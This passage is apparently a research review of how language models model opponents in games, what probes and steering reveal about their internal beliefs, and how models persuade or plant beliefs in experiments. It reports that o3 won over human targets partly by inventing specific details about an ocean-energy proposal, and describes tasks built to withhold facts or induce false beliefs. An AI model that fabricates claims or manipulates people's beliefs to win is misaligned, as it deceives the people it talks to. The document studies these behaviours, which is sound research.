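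The description that fits a player best can still fit badly. Sohail and colleagues also simulated players who followed the best-fitting description and compared them with the real ones. Without the prediction step, GPT-4.1 chose to work in only 5 percent of rounds, whereas the simulated reinforcement learners worked in 59 percent. GPT-4.1 was hardly learning and had more or less settled on shirking. When it had to predict first, it worked in 47 percent of rounds, close to the 44 percent in the simulations. For GPT-5, the simulations matched how often it worked and what it earned, but not how often it changed its choice.

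The prediction step raised GPT-4.1's earnings from 18.5 to 27.8 cents a round, about as much as people earned. The model might already have been able to predict the employer but used its prediction only when it had to write it down. Or, more simply, the step may have made the model vary its choices. Across the eight groups of people and models, those that changed their choice more often earned more, with a correlation of 0.74. That would help explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash earned more even though its predictions were worse than a coin toss.

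In a second game, rock-paper-scissors disguised with the letters J, Q and Z, the players faced programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps. GPT-5 beat the human average against all three. As the programs reasoned more steps, GPT-5 did better, people did slightly worse and DeepSeek did much worse. Adding a prediction step made DeepSeek's decline less steep but didn't raise its overall score. The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because GPT-5 could see the last ten rounds in its prompt, while people had to remember them and had three seconds to choose. The comparison with DeepSeek's chat model, which saw the same information as GPT-5, is better evidence that newer reasoning models can adapt to an opponent nobody has described to them.

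Sohail and colleagues also estimated what level of opponent each player thought it was facing in each round. Against all three programs, GPT-5 usually reasoned one step beyond its opponent, as it should. People showed this pattern clearly only against the simplest program.

If this estimate measures the skill that wins the game, players who were at the right level more often should have scored higher. The correlation was 0.12 for GPT-5, 0.16 for people and 0.18 for DeepSeek, none of them statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A correlation is harder to find for the models because runs of the same model with the same prompt differ little. The estimates are also rough, since nearly half of the rounds showed no dominant belief and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. But the human participants did vary, and even among them a better estimate of the opponent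 was at most weakly related to winning.

All these methods examine only a model's outputs, so they can't establish whether a model that doesn't respond to an opponent's habits has detected them. Researchers have begun to study this question by decoding beliefs from models' internal activity.

### When the score comes from the software

Measures inferred from choices are reliable only if those choices are recorded accurately. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) ran 1,855 games with seven language models for *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, and later published a correction that made much weaker claims than the first version.

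Quantal response equilibrium models imperfect players, who choose better actions more often, but not always. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(λU), where U is its expected payoff and λ, the rationality parameter, sets how strongly the player responds to payoffs. If one action is worth 2 points and another 1, a player with λ = 0 chooses the better one half the time. With λ = 1 the player chooses it 73 percent of the time, and with λ = 5, 99 percent. In equilibrium, each player's expected payoffs are calculated from the other players' actual choice probabilities. Fitting λ to a language model's moves seems to give a single number for its strategic skill, and the first version compared these numbers with estimates for people.

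In the main game, which involves bluffing, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns 3 points. If a player catches a bluff, that player gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If a player challenges an honest claim, the challenger loses 2 and the other player gains 2. Another game tested whether a model could predict how confident a partner would be in interpreting its clue.

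The first version reported a correlation of −0.95 between the models' ratings in these two games. Models that understood a partner well seemed to be bad at bluffing, and vice versa. This would have been striking evidence that the two abilities are separate.

The problem was a limit of 1,024 tokens on each answer, including the model's hidden reasoning. Two of the models often reached the limit before they wrote an answer, and the software then recorded a default move as the model's choice. In the bluffing game, the default was to claim 1 and never bluff. It accounted for 99.5 percent of the recorded moves by Kimi K2, a reasoning model from Moonshot, and 86 percent of those by GPT-5-mini.

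In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a model that gave no answer was recorded as defecting by default, and these defaults made up 78 percent of Kimi K2's moves. Because the other models mostly cooperated, Kimi K2 beat them and looked like a shrewd strategist. In a comparison auction, the default happened to be the equilibrium bid, so a model that gave no answer looked perfectly rational.

These defaults also explain why models appeared to approach equilibrium as they played. The first version reported that when a player held a 3 or less, the rate of bluffing settled close to 34 percent, which it gave as the equilibrium rate. Among real answers, the rate stayed between 48 and 64 percent, and the defaults had pulled the average down. The equilibrium rate was also wrong, because in the game the models played it is two thirds for players holding a 3 or less, and one third for all players.

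The correction also removed the evidence for a negative correlation. After the researchers rebuilt the ratings properly, the correlation was −0.81. After they removed the invalid moves, only four models had usable ratings in both games, and the correlation was −0.36, with an interval from −0.96 to 0.85. For the same four models it had been −0.98 before the correction, because their ratings included easy wins over opponents whose moves the software had filled in. With four models, even a perfect correlation would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Pechon-Elkins and Chun conclude that their data can neither establish nor rule out a trade-off.

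The rationality parameter, λ, also turned out to be less informative. For the models with real answers, a fixed rate of bluffing predicted new choices better than quantal response equilibrium did. GPT-4o-mini had the highest λ in the bluffing game, 1.11, but it bluffed least, and the researchers warn against treating either λ or the bluffing rate as a measure of strategic ability. The randomness setting used to generate the answers also affects λ, and the researchers could not isolate that effect. They withdrew the comparison with people.

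Empty answers were less likely to affect the other experiments in this section. Riemer and colleagues asked again when a model's answer didn't fit the required format, but seldom had to. Sohail and colleagues set no limit on the length of answers and accepted only valid choices.

Prompt wording is harder to control. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the same bluffing game, with the same payoffs, as a story about claims and challenges, as a formal mechanism, and as a bare list of payoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed on 59, 59 and 58 percent of low numbers. GPT-4o-mini bluffed on 8 percent with the story, 67 percent with the formal description and 65 percent with the bare list. Each model played only ten games per wording, and the wordings differed in more than style. Only the story used the word "bluff", and the other two showed the range of allowed claims more prominently. Still, Claude Haiku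 bluffed about seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini with the story and slightly less often with the other two descriptions.

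## Measurements inside models: beliefs that are present but not used

When a model fails to exploit an opponent's habit, researchers can search the model's internal activity for signs that it detected the habit.

A language model passes text through a series of layers. After each layer it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, the list has 2,880 numbers. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. Researchers record the activations in many games where they know the answer to a question, such as whether the opponent favors rock. They adjust the probe's weights, but not the model, until the probe gives that answer, then test it on new games.

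Suppose a model had only three activations, 1, 2 and −1, and training had set the probe's weights to 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The weighted sum is 1, which the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−sum)), converts to a 73 percent probability that the opponent favors rock.

Activation steering adds a multiple of the probe's weights to the model's activations as it runs, to change what the model does. In the example, adding twice the weights gives 2, 2.5 and −1, and the probe reads 84 percent. If the model then plays more as it would against an opponent who really favors rock, it was probably using this information.

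Steering is needed in addition to probing because a probe can detect information that the model never uses. A doctor can tell from a poker player's pulse that the player is nervous, but the player doesn't check his pulse before betting.

### Decoded and stated beliefs in three games

In 2026, researchers used both methods on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b. These are open-weight models, which anyone can download and look inside. The models played three games with hidden information:

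- In a repeated matrix game, the model and one opponent each choose A or B in every round. The payoffs are random numbers from 0 to 10, and the opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer.
- In generalized Kuhn poker, three players each hold one card numbered from 1 to 20 and bet for up to three rounds.
- In The Chameleon, three of four players know a secret word, and the fourth knows only a list of 16 candidates. Each player says one related word, and the fourth tries to blend in and guess the secret.

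The researchers decoded each model's beliefs about five hidden facts at the moment it chose a move, and also asked the model to state those beliefs in words. The facts were the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of a matrix game, an opponent's card, the secret word and the identity of the chameleon. The decoded belief was more accurate than the stated one in every case except the secret word, where they had compared the activations with the model's own vocabulary instead of training a probe. They call the difference in accuracy the observation-belief gap.

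The comparison favors the probes, which were trained on about 2,600 matrix games with known answers, while the models got one question and no practice. But this training doesn't fully explain the probes' accuracy. For Llama, the researchers trained an equally simple formula on the raw record of play. It did nearly as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent played A, which only requires counting. It did no better than chance at identifying the game's equilibrium or which of two possible opponents the model faced, while the probe did much better at both. Llama had evidently worked out something that the record does not directly contain.

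The models' beliefs became less accurate when the models had to combine several inferences. In this test, the prompt described two possible opponents, and the model had to recognize which one it was playing.

| Steps | What the prompt gives for each possible opponent | What the model must work out | Accuracy of the decoded belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How often it plays A | Which frequency fits the record | Above 75% in the larger models |
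| 2 | How often it plays A in red rounds and in blue rounds | A separate frequency for each color, then the match | Below 65% |
| 3 | Its payoffs | Its equilibrium strategy, then the match | The same or lower, sometimes near 50% |

Some errors are unavoidable, because two opponents can play alike. But the models could estimate an opponent's strategy and find an equilibrium separately, and had trouble when one task required both. A more flexible probe showed the same decline, so the simplicity of the linear probe doesn't explain it.

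The beliefs also drifted away from Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability given new evidence. In one prompt, the first possible opponent plays A 28 percent of the time and the second plays it 63 percent of the time. Each A should therefore multiply the odds in favor of the second by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25, and each B should multiply them by 0.37/0.72 = 0.51. After five A's and three B's, odds that started even should be nearly 8 to 1. Early in a matrix game, the decoded beliefs changed by about the right amount. By round 10, the correlation between the actual and correct changes had fallen to less than half its initial value, and the models were reacting too little to new evidence. In the other two games this happened by the third turn.

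### From belief to action

For the matrix games, the researchers compared each model's payoff with the payoff from choosing the best response to the belief decoded from that model. The best response gave a higher payoff in about 95 percent of games for all three models. Best-responding to the beliefs that the models stated in words also gave higher payoffs than the models' actual choices. The researchers call this the belief-action gap.

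The 95 percent includes very small gains. The researchers scored each model by the probabilities it gave to A and B, so a model that chose the better action 99 percent of the time would still gain slightly by always choosing it. They reached the same conclusion when they counted only each model's most likely action. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's own play covered 34.4 percent of the distance from random to optimal play, and best-responding to its decoded belief would have covered 96.2 percent of the remaining distance.

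These two percentages suggest that Llama had accurate beliefs about its opponent but didn't use them, though the games may not have required much knowledge of the opponent. In one of the researchers' example prompts, action A earns 4.2 or 4.4 points, depending on the opponent's move, and action B earns 9.6 or 7.9, so B is better whatever the opponent does. When payoffs are independent random numbers, a player has an action that is always better in half of all such games.

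The table gives average payoffs when the game's payoffs are random between 0 and 10 and the opponent's probability of playing A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The two rows for Llama apply the researchers' percentages to this scale.

| Player | Average payoff per round | Share of the distance from random to optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 5.00 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.46 | 34% |
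| Assumes the opponent plays A half the time, and best-responds | 6.17 | 87% |
| Best-responds to Llama's decoded belief | 6.31 | 97% |
| Knows the opponent's strategy | 6.35 | 100% |

In the matrix games, a player who ignored the opponent but could compare two averages would have earned far more than Llama did. The belief-action gap in these games therefore came mostly from Llama failing to work out which action had the higher payoff. Only a small part of its loss came from neglecting what it knew about the opponent.

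Llama 3.1 preferred the letter A. When A was the best response, it often gave A a probability above 90 percent, but when B was the best response, B's probability was much lower and varied widely. The model still preferred A when the researchers listed B first. Writing its decoded belief into the prompt partly corrected this preference. In general, adding a model's decoded belief to its prompt changed its choices considerably but did not reliably improve its payoffs. Similarly, in a rock-paper-scissors experiment by Riemer and colleagues, Llama-3 often chose badly even when told its opponent's next move.

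Steering had a weak effect. In the matrix games, the researchers pushed a model's activations toward a different opponent strategy and compared its choices with those it made when the opponent really played that way. Steering brought the choices closer in about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. In poker, gpt-oss-20b stayed at about 50 percent, and steering toward a different secret word in The Chameleon also had no effect beyond chance. The researchers think the models may convert their beliefs into moves poorly, or their moves may depend on a more complex representation that the probe only partly captures. The comparison of payoffs involves no steering, so it doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

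In a variant where the prompt always included the payoffs, the researchers measured how often each model chose the best response to its actual opponent. This rate fell from one step to two, as did the accuracy of the models' beliefs. With three steps, the best-response rate rose to 94 percent for Llama and 86 percent for Qwen, higher than with one step, even though the opponent's type was then hardest to decode. The researchers suggest that the models responded directly to the record and the payoffs without identifying the opponent.

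The design of the test may also explain this result. The opponents in the three-step condition played their equilibrium strategies, which sometimes give the other player the same expected payoff from either action. In the example prompt, the first type of opponent would play A about half the time, and the model would then earn about 6.4 points with either action. If such ties counted as best responses, a high rate is weak evidence of what the models understood.

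### What reasoning changes

The prompts in these experiments told the models to answer with only a single letter. This severely restricts a reasoning model such as gpt-oss-20b, and it makes calculation harder for any model.

The researchers also tested three models available only through their developers' interfaces, using stated beliefs because they couldn't see the models' activations. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without reasoning, was much closer to acting on its beliefs than the open-weight models. Best-responding to its stated beliefs would have raised its payoff in only 8.5 percent of games with two actions, but in 28.1 percent of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could reason in writing first. Their stated beliefs were more accurate, drifted from Bayes' rule more slowly and improved between one step and two, perhaps because the second color of round gave them more evidence.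 They also had almost no preference for a particular letter. The payoff comparison covers only GPT-5.4 mini, so it is still unclear how much of the gap between beliefs and actions remains in reasoning models.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar gap before and after reasoning, but in a task with no opponent. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b walk through a small grid, pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole map at every step. They decoded the model's "belief" about its position and whether it had the key, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They define the belief-action gap as a form of regret, the value of the best move under the decoded belief minus the value of the move the model made.

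Across 3,194 moves, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, but the decoded beliefs became less precise. On positions outside its training data, the probe identified the model's exact location 34.8 percent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 percent after. So reasoning seems to have made the model's moves fit its beliefs better without making those beliefs more precise.

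The first of these figures is shaky. Before reasoning, the inferred values predicted only 29.2 percent of the model's moves, barely better than the 25 percent expected from guessing among four directions, so the gap could reflect bad estimates of the model's values. After reasoning, the values predicted 45.2 percent. The more direct evidence comes from three cases in which the model correctly answered that a wall blocked the way and walked into it anyway.

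Okcu and colleagues also tested what controls the model's choice. When they gave it the beginning of a chain of reasoning from a different decision, it assigned a probability of 60 to 67 percent to the move from that reasoning and 13 to 17 percent to the move it had originally chosen. Adding one sentence that called the second-best move correct often changed its preference, though less often when the model was already confident.

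Editing the activations had much less effect. A probe on the last 12 tokens of reasoning could estimate how settled the model was on a move. But steering the activations at those tokens produced the intended move in only 3.6 percent of cases, no more than steering in a random direction. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with those from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8 percent. Okcu and colleagues warn that the model might still be using the information, and that other edits might work. How settled a model is also differs from which move it prefers, so the tokens where a probe can estimate how settled it is may not be a good place to change its move.

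### Beliefs about characters in stories

Steering has worked better on theory-of-mind questions than on moves. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), by Zhu and colleagues, tested Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B on stories about false beliefs. Linear probes on the models' attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens, could decode both what the main character believed and what an all-knowing reader would believe. The probes generally decoded the reader's belief more accurately. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025), probes could also decode a character's beliefs from the activations of LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that processes video.

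According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), steering along Zhu and colleagues' probe directions changed the models' performance, even on theory-of-mind tasks the probes had not been trained on. This is evidence that the models used the decoded beliefs to answer questions, though answering them requires only literal theory of mind.

Chulo and Joshi (*Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) steered Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and raised its accuracy on 1,000 questions about characters' beliefs from 32.5 to 46.7 percent. In the steered model, probes for 45 kinds of mental activity showed more emotional processing and less analytical processing, such as questioning. Chulo and Joshi conclude that theory of mind in these models depends on emotional understanding.

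That conclusion goes further than the evidence, which shows that the two changes happened together but not that one caused the other. *Decomposing Theory of Mind* (2025) trained its probes on short stories that Gemma had written to illustrate each activity, so a probe for "emotion" may partly detect a style of writing. The steering direction also came from the same type of belief question as the test, so it may not help with other social tasks.

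### Are the abilities in different places?

Steering one belief shows whether a model uses it. Researchers can test whether two whole abilities are separate by disabling the neurons that matter for one and checking whether the other still works. This test comes close to Sternberg's standard for modules.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, they estimated how much the answer would change if the neuron's activation came from the other problem in the pair. They then took the 0.1 percent of neurons most important to one task, gave them the activations from the altered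 problem, and tested the model on a different task.

This lowered accuracy by 25.9 percent on average when both tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 percent when they came from different domains. For neurons tied to formal reasoning, which included arithmetic, logic and computer code, accuracy fell by 32.0 percent within the domain and 3.0 percent outside it. For social reasoning, the drops were 7.9 and 2.0 percent, a much weaker contrast but in the same direction. All six models showed the overall pattern.

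Calculation in a game resembles the formal tasks, and opponent modeling resembles some of the social ones. But only two of the nine social tasks were about beliefs and goals, while others asked how someone feels after winning a competition or whether an action is morally acceptable. None required a model to predict an opponent and then act on the prediction, so the study doesn't show whether calculation and opponent modeling stay separate when a game needs both.

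An earlier experiment found no such separation. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) looked for theory-of-mind units, or individual activations that responded more strongly to stories about false beliefs than to stories about false photographs, a control Zaitchik introduced for children. They identified mathematical units by comparing hard and easy arithmetic. Switching off the top 1 percent of theory-of-mind units hurt performance on three theory-of-mind tests no more than switching off random units did. Switching off the mathematical units did more damage on all three tests.

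Jamaa and colleagues chose units that responded strongly, while Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. A unit can respond to a story without influencing what the model says about it, just as a probe can read information that the model doesn't use. Jamaa and colleagues also had only ten stories of each kind, and they suggest using more varied material. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against choosing units by how strongly they respond than against the separation.

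Persuasion depends on what a listener will take a message to mean. The closest research concerns pragmatics, or how people understand what is implied but not said. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested 48 models and found a correlation of 0.68 between their scores on theory of mind and on pragmatics. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than general language ability did. The researchers then looked inside models for units involved in theory of mind, using four sets of stories, one based on economic games about trust and fair division. They describe the overall evidence that the two abilities share machinery as suggestive.

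If so, persuasion may share mechanisms with opponent modeling, but understanding a hint is different from changing someone's mind. None of these three studies required a model to persuade anyone, so they can't show whether persuasion and calculation use different neurons. Han and colleagues' method would be hard to extend to persuasion because it needs pairs of problems with a definite correct next word, and a persuasive message can begin in many equally good ways.

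## Persuasion experiments: must a persuader model the target?

A language model might persuade by repeating arguments that usually work. To test whether it takes account of the person it is talking to, a researcher needs targets so different that no single set of arguments works on all of them.

Such a test looks for planning theory of mind, which means finding out what another agent believes and wants, and planning how to change those beliefs and desires so that the agent acts as one wishes. This requires more than the test with Sally's marble. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that a child may predict where Sally will look from the simple rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Someone who wants to talk a friend into a vegan diet has to know whether the friend cares about animals, worries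 about the climate or hates cooking, and may have to ask.

### A target who can know too much

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), by Moore, Cooper and colleagues, introduced MindGames, a persuasion game designed so that the standard pitch fails. (The MINDGAMES arena for hidden-role games is unrelated.) A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals, and then the target chooses one. Each proposal raises, lowers or has no effect on each of three things, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, but the target knows only five. The table fills out one of the paper's examples, about policy on language models, with the four facts the target lacks in brackets.

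| | Safety and control | Development speed | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | no effect | (raises it) | no effect |
| Proposal B | no effect | (raises it) | (raises it) |
| Proposal C | (lowers it) | no effect | raises it |

Suppose the target likes speed, safety and public trust. It gives a proposal one point for each of these that the proposal raises, takes one away for each that it lowers, and ignores facts it doesn't know. The persuader likes speed, dislikes public trust and doesn't care about safety, so she wants proposal A.

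| What the target has heard | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A raises speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A raises speed, C lowers safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

In the second row, A and C are tied, and the target settles ties by keeping whichever proposal it preferred first. So the persuader has to make C less appealing as well as praise A. She must also keep quiet about B, the best proposal for the target, because either fact about B would tie it with A, and both would put it ahead.

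Every game has this structure, but the facts and the target's preferences change between games. If the target had disliked fast development, the sentence that helped persuade it would have made it less likely to agree.

In the "revealed" condition, the persuader sees what the target knows and likes, and can win with a single well-chosen message. In the "hidden" condition, she has to find this out by asking, then work out which two facts will change the target's mind and disclose only those two.

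In the first experiments, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully, believed every fact it was told, never volunteered information and always picked the proposal with the most points. Flattery and appeals to authority had no effect on it. GPT-4o read each message to detect questions and disclosed facts, and the program replied with stock sentences.

A persuader who discloses facts at random rarely wins. Of the nine facts, two are needed, two do harm and five don't matter. With six random picks, repeats allowed, the persuader avoids both harmful facts 22 percent of the time, and in 34 percent of those cases has named both useful ones. The success rate is therefore 7.5 percent, and no other number of picks does better. Moore and colleagues used a slightly higher figure, 10 percent, as the level of chance in their experiments with the program.

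### Models that calculate but don't ask

The 2025 study compared several language models with 124 people, who played a total of 401 games. When the target's mind was revealed, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78 percent of games and people won 22 percent. When it was hidden, people won 29 percent and significantly outperformed o1-preview, whose score wasn't reliably above chance.

The other reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, also did well in the revealed condition, winning about 70 percent of the time. GPT-4o and two Llama models, which don't reason at length before answering, won 20 percent or less. In the hidden condition, all the models did about as badly as o1-preview. Training in reasoning had evidently improved the models' calculation without teaching them to gather the information they needed.

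In its first message, o1-preview disclosed an average of 2.3 facts, compared with 0.5 for people. People's success rate rose from zero after one message to 20 percent after three and 29 percent after all eight, while the models did no better with eight messages than with one.

In 2026 Moore and colleagues repeated the experiment with o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, and compared it with the same human games.

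| Persuader | Target's mind | Games won | Questions per game | Facts disclosed per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Hidden | 29% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| People | Revealed | 22% | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| o3 | Hidden | 6% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| o3 | Revealed | 65% | 3.3 | 4.0 |

People beat o3 when both had to find out what the target thought, and o3 beat people when both were told. With about 200 games behind each percentage, neither difference is likely to be chance. A single ability that raises both scores can't explain this crossover, and neither can the greater difficulty of the hidden condition.

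In one published game that o3 lost, it opened by announcing that its proposal would speed up development and raise public trust, then learned that the target disliked both. Near the end, knowing that the target also disliked safety, o3 claimed that the proposal's effect on safety was a "10-unit swing" and its other effects were mild. The argument had no effect because the target considers only whether a proposal raises or lowers something, not by how much.

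### What the crossover separates

Moore and colleagues think people have a causal theory of mind, in which beliefs and desires produce behavior, while o3 has an associative one, which links observable patterns without representing their causes. They argue that in the revealed condition, o3 only has to match the target's listed likes to the listed facts.

That seems to understate what o3 did. To win 65 percent of games with randomly drawn tastes, it had to work out how a target with those tastes would respond to each possible disclosure, including the ones to avoid. A persuader that can do this has a usable model of how beliefs and desires lead to a choice, however it represents that model internally. In the hidden condition, the persuader must also notice which facts about the target it is missing and get them before trying to persuade.

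The 2025 study also tested models on four changed versions of the hidden game, and the results support this narrower reading. A hint that it might be worth asking about the target's preferences didn't improve o1-preview's success rate, but one complete example of a well-played game raised it to 60 percent. In another version, o1-preview had to choose explicitly on each turn between asking something and disclosing something, and it won 80 percent of its games, about as many as in the revealed condition. With only 20 games per version, the true rate could be from about 58 to 92 percent, but even 58 percent is far above chance.

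GPT-4o and the Llama models also asked more when pushed to, and in some versions they asked in every game, but they still didn't win more often. So the weaker models couldn't use the answers they got, while o1-preview's problem was that it seldom got answers, which it was able to use. Whether the gap between the agents closed depended on which of these problems the researchers fixed.

A single cause could still explain the crossover if it helped in one condition and hurt in the other. One candidate is how quickly a persuader starts making its case. Disclosing information early helps in the revealed condition, where the first message can win, and hurts in the hidden one, where the first message is a guess. If so, o3's weakness would be more that it discloses too early than that it fails to understand minds. o1-preview's score jumped when each turn became an explicit choice, which fits this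 explanation well, though Moore and colleagues don't report the same variants for o3.

Moore and colleagues concede several other explanations. The hidden game needs more steps, so o3 may do worse because it is bad at planning a sequence of moves when some information is missing, whether or not a mind is involved. To separate poor planning from trouble modeling minds, researchers would need a control like Zaitchik's photograph, such as an equally long game about a machine whose settings the player has to look up. One of the 2025 variants came close, since it told the models they were dealing with an automated system and avoided words such as "think" and "believe". It made o1-preview ask more, but Moore and colleagues single out only the other two variants, the worked example and the forced choice, for large gains in success.

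Limited working memory is a weaker explanation for o3's results. A persuader must track up to 17 pieces of information, which is hard for people, but o3 handled the same facts and tastes well in the revealed condition. Limited working memory may explain why people won so few games in that condition. Some people won every game and others won none, and the researchers suspect that many never fully understood the instructions.

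Oddly, people did slightly worse when they were told everything (p = 0.071). If the hidden game were the revealed game with an extra step, nobody should do better at it. People who were told everything still asked 3.4 questions a game, a habit that is useful with other people but gains nothing here. The researchers also reran the revealed condition later because of an error, so the two groups of human games come from different periods.

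GPT-4o reads the messages, and any disclosed fact it misses never reaches the target. Moore and colleagues had a person check 74 of the 9,088 messages. GPT-4o had missed 8 of the 34 that disclosed a fact and 3 of the 17 that asked a question, and had raised one false alarm. The missed facts probably lost both people and o3 some games, but they can't explain o3's 6 percent win rate, because o3 won 65 percent when the same program read its messages.

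The most serious objection is that the target, which reveals nothing unless asked, may simply be a poor partner for o3. People normally volunteer the information a listener needs, and language models learn from conversations in which they do.

### When the target is a person

Two further experiments in 2026 replaced the program with people. In the first, targets role-played assigned preferences, such as liking safety and disliking development speed, and each earned a dollar for choosing the proposal that best fit those preferences. In the second, targets answered a survey about their real preferences and then chose for themselves. A persuader could now win by changing what the target cared about as well as what they knew.

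| Target | Persuader | Target's mind | Games kept | Games won | Questions | Facts disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned tastes | People | Hidden | 44 | 34% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Assigned tastes | People | Revealed | 62 | 35% | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Assigned tastes | o3 | Hidden | 43 | 51% | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Assigned tastes | o3 | Revealed | 35 | 66% | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Own tastes | People | Hidden | 57 | 37% | 1.3 | 2.6 |
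| Own tastes | People | Revealed | 48 | 54% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Own tastes | o3 | Hidden | 23 | 43% | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| Own tastes | o3 | Revealed | 18 | 94% | 1.1 | 4.9 |

The crossover disappeared, and o3 now won more often than human persuaders in every comparison, though only its leads in the revealed condition were statistically significant. When targets played assigned tastes and their mental state was hidden, o3 asked fewer than one question every two games and still won half of them. It asked the same kind of target more questions when it already had the answers, so it can't have been asking because it lacked information.

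The researchers kept 184 of the 413 games in the role-playing experiment. They excluded 47 that broke off early and 182 in which the target's first choice, made before any message arrived, didn't fit the assigned tastes. In the experiment with real preferences they kept 146 of 422, and the 94 percent figure comes from only 18 games, with 17 wins and one loss. Persuaders couldn't influence the filter, because it used choices made before the conversation, but it removed 78 percent of o3's finished games in that group and 52 percent of the corresponding human ones.

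o3's lead doesn't depend on the filter. When Moore and colleagues put all the finished games back, o3 still beat human persuaders in both revealed conditions, and in the hidden condition with real preferences its lead became significant as well.

People were much easier to persuade than the program, even with the same facts. The researchers fed the facts disclosed in each conversation to the program's decision rule and recorded what it would have chosen. When the targets' tastes were assigned and their minds were hidden from the persuader, human persuaders won 34 percent of their games, but the same facts would have persuaded the program in 2 percent. With o3 as the persuader, the figures were 51 and 2 percent.

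Much of the difference seems to come from ties. In the example about language models, hearing only that A speeds up development leaves A and C tied, and the program stays with C. A person who can see that the other player wants A may well agree to it, since they lose nothing by it. Across the role-playing games, people made the same choice as the program 61 percent of the time, and in another 20 percent they made a different choice that was equally good on the facts disclosed. In the remaining 19 percent they chose better than the program would have. The program almost never made the better choice, so gullibility isn't a good explanation for the persuaders' success in this experiment.

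If a target gives way on a tie, the persuader needs only one good argument instead of two. Some targets also said what they wanted without being prompted, for instance by asking which option would do most for the environment, so the persuader had less to find out.

Moore and colleagues' statistics give little support to their suggestion that o3 won by flooding its targets with information. With the type of persuader held constant, the number of facts disclosed had no detectable relation to success in either experiment. In the role-playing games, longer messages were associated with less success. o3 kept its advantage in those games after adjustment for volume, so something else helped it.

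o3 may have persuaded targets by making things up. The game specifies only whether a proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect something, but in a game about ocean energy, o3 told a target that 2 percent of the revenue from its proposal would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral, that underwater frames would act as artificial reefs, and that the work would pause if sensors detected wildlife. The target asked several skeptical questions, received more such details and finally agreed. A human persuader could also have invented these details, but would have needed to come up with plausible marine engineering quickly.

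These experiments show that a persuader can succeed without asking about its target. They are weaker evidence that it can succeed without modeling the target, because listeners may volunteer information that the persuader can use to model them. o3 may have adapted to what people told it. The same messages had little success against the program, which shows that o3 rarely used this information to pick the exact facts required, but people could be persuaded without that precision.

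Moore and colleagues expect that human persuaders might regain their advantage with targets who weigh arguments carefully instead of responding to surface cues. They have not tested this. The program was an extreme case of such a target, and it was the only one o3 failed to persuade.

### Changing beliefs without talking

An agent can also change what others believe by arranging what they see. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the Sally-Anne test by asking models to bring about beliefs in others instead of inferring them.

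Suppose the goal is for Olivia to believe the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby. The model can put the machine in the kitchen, send Olivia in to see it, send her out, and then move the machine to the lobby, as long as it keeps her away from there. A goal can also be about what one person thinks another believes. If Liam and Olivia both see the machine in the kitchen, and Liam leaves before Olivia sees it being moved, he will wrongly believe that she still thinks it is there.

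Slater and colleagues combined up to three such goals in a task and set each of 120 combinations in five places, including a hospital, a hotel and a wedding reception. Six models attempted all 600 tasks. Forty people did 15 tasks each, using a click-and-drag display instead of text. They first had to pass two easy tasks, which screened out anyone who couldn't use the interface. Each task also had a question-and-answer version, in which the model read a story whose events had already produced the beliefs and had to answer every question about them correctly. The table gives the four strongest models' results on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

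| Model | Answered every question | Brought the beliefs about |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

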